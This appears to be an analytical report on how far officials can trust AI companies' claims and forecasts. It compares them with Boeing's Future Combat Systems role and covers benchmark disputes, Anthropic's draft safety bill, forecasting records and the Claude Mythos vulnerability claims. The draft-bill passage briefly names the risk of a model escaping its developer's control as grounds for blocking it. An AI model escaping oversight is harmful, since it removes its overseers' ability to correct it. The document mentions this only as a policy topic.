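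Competition also makes AI companies' claims easier to check. OpenAI's announcement called GPT-6 Astra "state-of-the-art" in software engineering, among other fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 164 on Epoch AI's software index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI may have had other tests in mind, so its statement was not necessarily false, but a buyer could discover the disagreement without trusting either company. Boeing faced no such comparison after 2002. Competition is a much weaker check on AI companies' forecasts, because rivals share an interest in persuading people that AI as a whole will soon be far more powerful.

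Outsiders have to rely on the developer's claims about an unreleased model unless they can check what the model produced. Mathematicians can read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though they can't use the models Alpöge worked with. But they can't tell from a correct proof how many other problems the models failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how much the human helped. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

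In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines how much the company disclosed about them. OpenAI provided full proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for 42 percent of the results. It withdrew three proofs within days, and another 14 needed repairs. The number of problems attempted is known in this case, about 4,000, which makes the success rate about 9 percent. But the company published its prompts for only ten of the results, so there was much better evidence that the proofs were correct than of how the model found them.

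### Contracts and commissions

Boeing also helped the Army decide what it should want and how to test it. AI companies have similar influence, but so far much less.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the contracts were to run for two years. The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. GovConWire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities* adds that the contracts were also meant to help the companies understand national security needs.

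This last purpose is a little like FCS, because a company that learns about an agency's problems while building prototypes is well placed to suggest what the agency should buy next. But the differences are larger. Each ceiling is only about 1 percent of the value of Boeing's 2006 contract, and the Pentagon may pay less than the ceiling. The Army also had only one integrator, while the Pentagon hired four competitors to do similar work and could compare their results and advice.

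In June 2025 the Army also swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201*, they were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They would serve part-time as senior advisors on "targeted projects". Three more joined in June 2026, including the chief technology officer of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Weil has since left OpenAI, according to Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*.

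The first four executives did not plan to recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Defense Department. Army spokesperson Steve Warren defended this by saying that they were not senior decision-makers, that they would not make acquisition decisions, and that the Army had no interest in favouring any company. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that concern continues because some of the executives' employers hold large defence contracts.

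Warren's defence addresses only part of the problem. An adviser can stay out of every purchase and still influence what the Army thinks it needs, and Boeing's influence on FCS was mostly of that kind. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* credits the first four executives with "strategic counsel" on its critical challenges and says their work has had an influence. If that counsel included advice to buy more commercial software, it may have been good advice, but Palantir has been urging the Army to do so for years. The Army would need to hear the same advice from someone who does not sell software before treating it as independent.

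Still, seven part-time advisers are a much smaller presence than Boeing's staff on FCS. We have seen no evidence that any of the seven steered a contract to an employer.

### Anthropic's draft bill

AI companies may have more influence over how governments judge them. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it contained proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

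Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a company could pay its own evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

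The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI.

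Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that would set standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would not allow the department to set standards for them later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

We think Bullock's objection is the most serious. A rule against paying for a particular result does not stop an evaluator from wanting the company's business next year. Of everything AI companies have proposed to governments, this proposal comes closest to Boeing's role in testing FCS. It goes further in one respect, because the Army kept its own test command.

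Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, still thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on the companies' security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic may also have had reasons other than money for wanting courts involved. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would use the rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

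The bill was also only a proposal, and people outside the company could criticize it as soon as they saw it. Within days Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Congress also had a competing bill to compare with this one. By contrast, the Army had already agreed to Boeing's role in testing when GAO questioned it.

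### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI has already paid for a test of its own models. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased o3 model could solve more than 25 percent of the problems. Mark Chen, its research chief, said every model then available scored below 2 percent.

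The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned the funding and that many of the people who worked on the problems had not known about it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not reveal OpenAI's involvement without permission. It asked for permission before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor,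 and it admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

OpenAI had the answers to a test when it announced a record score on it. The Decoder reports that the company had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician would not vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own test.

Epoch AI published that test on 18 April 2025, days after OpenAI released o3, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports. The released model scored about 10 percent.

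OpenAI had a reasonable defence. Chen had said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the results OpenAI published at the time also included a lower-bound score. Epoch AI thought the scores might differ because OpenAI had used more computing power or better supporting software, or because the two tests used different sets of problems (180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's).

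If anything, the lower score suggests that OpenAI did not train o3 on the answers, because a model that had memorised them would probably have scored well above 10 percent. But the headline figure was for a system that customers could not buy, so buyers who expected the product to match it would have been disappointed. Dismissing the claim entirely would also have been a mistake, because the released model scored about five times as high as anything available in December.

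Both o3 scores came from a test with serious faults. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the benchmark's problems and released a new version in June 2026, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI had no reason to want these errors, but independence did not prevent them.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI now discloses this alongside the benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4, a set of 43 of the hardest problems, so it missed about one. The o3 dispute is therefore weak evidence of what models can do today.

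No company could have seen the answers to Adamczewski and Bloom's newer test beforehand, because it consists of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A computer checks each proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

### Which claims the comparison fits

FCS is a poor guide to claims about models on public sale, which a few days of testing can often settle.

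The comparison with a lead systems integrator is a better guide to claims about unreleased models, though usually only for a while. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claims about o3 for four months, whereas the first large-scale trial of Future Combat Systems was due nine years after development began.

An AI company's cost and schedule promises resemble those of the FCS contractors when the government pays the company to develop something new and bears the risk of failure. An agency that buys access to an existing model at a published price takes little of that risk. AI companies' warnings of danger have no counterpart in FCS.

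The comparison fits dated forecasts best. Nobody can test them when the company makes them, the company may profit long before the forecast date, and its rivals often have reason to agree. An AI company's forecast deserves more suspicion than the FCS schedule did, for two reasons. The schedule came from the Army, while an AI company is usually forecasting the success of its own products. The Army also specified what FCS had to do and by when, whereas a company that forecasts AGI may leave both the date and the meaning vague. An official can still ask the company to be specific and check how its earlier forecasts turned out.

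## How have AI companies' forecasts turned out?

Most AI company forecasts that we can check so far gave dates that were too early, in the best-documented case by about a year. But OpenAI underestimated how well AI would do in mathematics. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is not due yet. Forecasters with nothing to sell have also made large errors, and several underestimated AI.

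### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all" of it, though programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. The first prediction had a number and a deadline, September 2025, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts about AI. But Amodei did not say whose code he meant or what would count.

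Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, checked the forecast that October in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He applied it to Anthropic alone, which he considered the charitable reading. From public statements and private conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning added to code that other employees use. On a minority of teams the share was around 90 percent. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90 than to 50 percent if he counted all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Most people would not count those scripts, so he concluded that the forecast was wrong.

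Amodei did not concede this. In September he had said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff pressed him, he changed this to "on many teams", but journalists reported the first version. This worried Greenblatt more than the missed deadline did, and we think he was right, because an official can allow for a company's late forecasts only if the company is honest about when they come true.

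Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail. He guessed that the result earned him a little over one "bit" of credit against Amodei, meaning the outcome was slightly more than twice as likely on his view as on Amodei's. One missed deadline is therefore fairly weak evidence about which of two forecasters to trust.

The company figures for how much of Anthropic's code AI writes rose during 2026. In January Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code, its coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. In June the company said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged code (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the share was above 90 percent by September,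 according to Anthropic's amended filing for a public share offering.

Anthropic therefore reached 90 percent about a year after Amodei's deadline. He had expected this within six months, and it took up to eighteen, which is proportionally almost as late as SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Greenblatt had guessed that it would take nine to fifteen months, which was probably also a little too optimistic if the June and September figures measure the same thing.

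The forecast looks worse if Amodei meant programmers in general. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, according to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Surveys by Sonar and JetBrains, which both make tools for programmers, give lower figures. Cross (2026) reports the JetBrains result in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*.

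| Whose code | Date | What the figure covers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Merged lines, by Greenblatt's estimate | about 50% |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | The whole company, by a spokesperson's account | 70 to 90% |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Merged code | over 80% |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Contributions to the codebase | over 90% |
| Google | April 2026 | New code, subject to engineers' approval | 75% |
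| Microsoft | April 2025 | The company's code | about 30% |
| US programmers on GitHub | Study published January 2026 | Functions in the Python language | about 29% |
| People in Sonar's survey | 2025 | Code that AI wrote or significantly assisted | 42% |
| People in JetBrains' survey | 2026 | Code that AI generated | 47% |

None of these figures measures how much faster programmers work. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 useful lines a day and now also has a model produce 900 lines that are barely worth having. AI then writes 90 percent of the code, but the programmer gets little more done. In late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's merged code, employees estimated that it made them only 20 to 40 percent faster. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but The Decoder called the real productivity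 gain unclear.

Greenblatt concluded from the episode that he should trust Amodei's offhand remarks much less than precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models. He believes the precise claims because the company has more ways of catching errors in them. The two figures from January 2026 support him, since the spokesperson's range was lower than Cherny's figure and fits the later data better. An official who discounts all of Anthropic's claims equally will trust the offhand remarks too much or the technical reports too little.

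### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national plan on AI. Its announcement said, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but the document it submitted said only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The announcement cited an essay by Amodei, which also said that such systems might take much longer. Greenblatt compares these versions in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025. Since a forecast that something "could" happen is never wrong, he had to assume a probability, and he took Anthropic to mean about 50 percent.

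Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. It would work alone for days or weeks, and its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred from this that powerful AI should be able to do three kinds of work with little or no human help:

- research and development (R&D) on AI itself, at least as fast as people would do it;
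- the remote part of scientific R&D at almost any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. He gave powerful AI about a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027.

If powerful AI does not arrive in time, the result will favour Greenblatt by a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, because a miss was 94 percent likely on his view and 50 percent likely on Anthropic's. If it does arrive, the ratio will be more than 8 in Anthropic's favour. An official should therefore conclude little from a miss, but trust Anthropic's forecasts a good deal more after a hit.

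Greenblatt wanted to learn before 2027 who was right. Anthropic had published little about what it expected in early 2026, so he worked out what should happen if its forecast was on track. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and compressed its timeline to fit Anthropic's earlier date.

| Date | How much AI speeds up research engineers | What AI can usually do alone |
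|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | – | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower. He thought December 2026 would look much like the first row, with engineers about 1.75 times faster and models completing tasks that take nearly a day.

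His main reason was that the length of the software tasks models could complete had been growing at a fairly steady rate, and it would have to grow much faster for Anthropic's forecast to come true. He also expected the last few skills needed for full automation to be hard to train. He gave some weight to a counterargument that relied less on trends. Models had barely been able to do software engineering on their own 18 months earlier and were now fairly good at it, so another 18 months might be enough to automate it.

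### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusually deep access. They estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

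METR's estimate measures overall progress, whereas Greenblatt's markers measure how much faster engineers work. Overall progress speeds up less because faster engineers still have to wait for computing power and good ideas. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent. By that conversion, METR's central estimate corresponds to engineers working ten times faster, which is twice the September marker and far above the 1.75 times he expected. He had put the chance of a speed-up of more than ten times by the end of 2026 at only about 15 percent.

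The true figure for engineers is probably below ten, because models may now also help with other parts of research. METR's range is also wide, and at its lower end AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times by our calculation, much closer to what Greenblatt expected. But the central estimate fits Anthropic's schedule better than Greenblatt's. Lifland and colleagues put the current speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Greenblatt's compressed version should have been roughly four months ahead by November.

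The marker for December has probably not been met. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), and people presumably led most of the rest. Claude's share of research engineering may be higher, because that is the easier part of the work to automate. Outsiders can't be sure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

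One part of Amodei's description of powerful AI has already come true. He wrote that it would be able to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a very clear example. But Anthropic forecast comparable ability across most disciplines.

Greenblatt had said in advance how he would revise his estimate. If events still matched Anthropic's timeline in June 2026, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15 percent. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and he thought Anthropic should expect it later. So a reader could think the evidence has made Anthropic's date much more likely and still reasonably expect it to be missed.

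The forecast is open until the middle of 2027. Amodei made another at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when he said AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months. The twelve months end in January 2027.

### Jobs

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned that entry-level jobs were at serious risk from AI. In May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and had expected it to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). He added that the risk remained.

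Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs (originally, half of entry-level ones, over one to five years). The same month, he said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. He changed his emphasis but did not say he had been wrong, and the period he originally gave has years left to run.

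Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, at estimated valuations of $1 trillion each, so they may have softened their forecasts to reassure investors and politicians. A year earlier, critics had said that the original warnings were good for business. If a company's interest can explain both a forecast and its withdrawal, it doesn't help much in deciding which to believe.

The employment data are more useful. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long workers from the jobs most exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May 2026, close to the total for all of 2025, and several blamed AI, though companies can have other reasons for layoffs. These figures support Altman's admission that he had expected too much too soon, but we can't tell from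 them whether the job losses are late or will never come.

### Other forecasts by AI companies

Each year on LessWrong, the writer jessicata publishes a collection of predictions about AI and scores the ones that have come due. The latest edition scores 11 predictions about 2025. By our count, nine were false or probably false, and eight of those nine were too optimistic about AI's progress. The only fully correct prediction came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that no system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

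Only two of the 11 forecasts came from heads of AI companies. One was Amodei's forecast about code. The other was a 2024 prediction by Elon Musk, who ran xAI, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata scored Musk's prediction as mostly false. Two forecasts are far too few to estimate an error rate for company leaders, though both erred in the direction one would expect given the leaders' interests.

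A score of "false" also doesn't show how close a forecast came. The list includes a prediction, made with 60 percent confidence, that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved less than eleven months after the deadline, though with Anthropic's models. An official who dismissed the idea at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong by the end of 2026.

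OpenAI's forecast, by contrast, was too cautious. In 2025 the company said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In mathematics, at least, the significant ones came about two years early. OpenAI had as much reason as its rivals to make AI sound powerful, but an official who discounted this forecast for that reason would have made it less accurate.

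### Forecasters without a product to sell

Forecasts can be wrong even when the forecasters don't profit from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a large tournament whose participants included specialists in AI and other fields, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years before either group had expected, and the superforecasters were further off than the specialists.

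The institute now also surveys a panel of experts, who expect AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, up from 2 percent, and to use 7 percent of US electricity, up from 1 percent. No one will be able to judge the accuracy of these forecasts for several years.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75 percent. Most of the qualitative predictions, however, were on pace.

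By then the group had already moved its forecasts later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. That estimate now looks too low. Greenblatt had assumed much the same, so an official who consulted both would have heard two independent forecasters agree on a point that both probably had wrong.

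The group then began to shorten its forecasts again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group defines this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

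Within days of METR's November report, all the update's authors thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all office work before 2028. As recently as August, under even their most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November was less than 4 percent. They projected from the new evidence in several ways and got dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. They published quickly and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors.

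Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they have gone slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also argues that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying their research was speeding up, and asks why anyone needed METR to confirm it.

Mowshowitz has a point, since the companies' claims of acceleration were broadly right and many readers had discounted them too heavily. But the companies, which had an interest in the claim, did not say how large the acceleration was. METR estimated its size and gave a range. A reader who took eight times as much code to mean eight times the progress would have been much further from METR's estimate than one who assumed no acceleration.

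Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Anthropic may have been more cautious here partly because a company can be sued over what it tells investors in a filing.

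None of these forecasters is completely independent of the companies or free of other motives. METR needed Anthropic's permission to see its evidence. Lifland and colleagues rely on METR's report and on Anthropic's figures for automation, so their forecasts should not count as a second confirmation of what Anthropic says. Lifland's group also wants governments and companies to pause or slow AI development, and short timelines make that case more urgent. However, it lengthened its timelines in December 2025 even though this weakened its case, so it does not simply publish whatever forecast supports its position.

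### How the errors compare

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | True of Anthropic by September 2026 | About a year too early, for Anthropic alone |
| Altman | More entry-level office jobs lost by mid-2026 | Little measurable change | Too early |
| OpenAI | "Very small discoveries" in 2026 | Proofs of major open problems | About two years too late |
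| Greenblatt | Engineers 1.75 times faster by the end of 2026 | AI makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast | Probably much too low |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | The *AI 2027* scenario | 65 to 75% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November | METR's estimate implies 1.7 times | Much too low |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold well after 2025 | July 2025 | Years too late |

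The company leaders' forecasts in this table were too early, and most of the outsiders' were too cautious. This roughly fits the case for discounting claims by interested parties, but the outsiders' errors were at least as large. An official who listened only to superforecasters would have been less prepared for AI's progress in mathematics than one who believed the companies but allowed for delay.

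The subject of a forecast may matter as much as who makes it. The forecasts about code and jobs depended on how quickly people would change the way they work, and the predicted dates were too early. OpenAI's forecast about discoveries depended mostly on what the models could do, and its predicted date was too late. Musk's forecast doesn't fit this pattern, and there are too few cases to be confident that the pattern holds. Still, an official could reasonably add a year or more to a company's date for widespread use and leave its date for a new capability unchanged.

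Even the direction of these errors is uncertain, because people choose which forecasts to quote. A chief executive who predicts something astonishing within six months is more likely to make the news than one who expects steady progress. As jessicata points out, people who make notable predictions about the near future are also more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Lists of quoted forecasts therefore make forecasters as a group look more excitable than they are.

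Deadlines also distort the sample. Someone who said in 2025 that AI would transform office work within a year was wrong, while someone who said it would take until 2045 can't be wrong for a long time. If AI progress keeps speeding up, many later mistakes will come from people who expected too little.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading avoids some of these problems because they scored their scenario's 2025 predictions as a set instead of picking out the most memorable. They graded their own work, but they had published the predictions in advance, so anyone can check the scores. No AI company leader in these examples has given officials a comparable list of predictions.

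## Were doubts about Claude Mythos justified?

Some of the doubts were justified. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it made strong claims about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and hardly anyone outside the company could check them. Within about two months, outside evidence supported most of these claims. Doubters who had asked for specific missing evidence had better grounds than those who had decided that the model was nothing new.

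### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, for example to steal data or shut down a system. Anthropic announced on 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in a few weeks, nearly all of them without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic called this a "leap" over earlier models. It also said that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, or turning them into working attacks.

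Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws in their own code first. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account and on whatever the partners chose to publish.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They could describe only a few of the flaws, because more than 99 percent were still unfixed and the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. An official could not conclude much from the missing details, since an honest company and an exaggerating one would both have withheld them.

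To show that it was not inventing findings, the company published cryptographic hashes of some of the undisclosed reports. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once the company publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed in April, so the company cannot make up a discovery afterwards. Until then, outsiders cannot use the hash to judge whether the flaw is serious.

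The number of serious flaws was partly an estimate. Security professionals working for Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues said that if the unchecked reports were equally accurate, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

Even so, this claim would have been risky if it were false. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in AI, and as partners they could soon see for themselves whether the model worked. Anthropic had also promised to report publicly within 90 days.

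### The doubters' best case

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport proposed that readers "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone independent had verified them. He pointed out that earlier models could already find and exploit vulnerabilities. Researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of a set of known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had already said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown ones. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on a well-known benchmark, up from 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, and Newport considered this solid but incremental progress.

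Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is quoted in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. She criticized Anthropic for giving no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that is not there). She added that Anthropic had not allowed even a limited release for independent evaluation, so experts could not validate its claims. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post, points out that the model's 244-page system card did not count the vulnerabilities or break them down by severity.

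We think Khlaaf's complaint was the most useful of these, because it identified what Anthropic needed to publish. Carlini and colleagues described flaws that automated tools had missed and reported no false alarms for one kind of flaw that software can confirm automatically. But a user needs to know the error rate for everything the model reports.

Anthropic supplied much of this six weeks later, in an update on 22 May. It said that reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were real and deserved a high or critical rating. More than a third of these reports were therefore wrong or overstated, which few readers would have guessed from the April figures.

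### What smaller models could find

The experiment that sceptics cited most came from AISLE, a start-up that builds AI security tools. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, asked cheap models, many of them free to download, to examine code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. They did much worse on a subtler flaw, which had been in another operating system, OpenBSD, for 27 years. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and the rest missed important steps or declared the code safe.

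The main limitation, which Fort acknowledged, was that he had given the models the relevant piece of code, often with a hint about what to consider, whereas a real search starts with a whole program and no hints. He described the results as an upper bound on what these models would achieve on their own.

A second limitation emerged after Fort published, when a reader gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran several models three times each on both versions. All of them found the flaw in the original code every time, but most also raised false alarms about the repaired code, and three did so in every run. For those three models, the alarm had a likelihood ratio of 1 in this small test, since they raised it whether or not the flaw was there.

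False alarms matter much more in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags a third of the sound pieces will produce about 3,340 reports, and somebody will have to check them all to find the 10 that are right. A researcher who shows the model only the flawed pieces won't see any of these false alarms.

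AISLE also had an interest in the result. Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE offers such a system. An official who discounts Anthropic's claims because of its interest should discount AISLE's for the same reason. In Fort's favour, he published the full transcripts, reported the damaging result about the repaired code and said that Mythos was almost certainly very capable.

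Some of the people who cited him were less careful. Newport presented Fort's experiment and a similar report by the head of Hugging Face, an AI company, as separate findings. A reader pointed out in the comments that the head of Hugging Face was quoting Fort's experiment. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three security experts and the AI critic Gary Marcus among others who quoted it. An official who heard from all these sceptics might have thought that several people had tested the claim, when they were mostly repeating one experiment.

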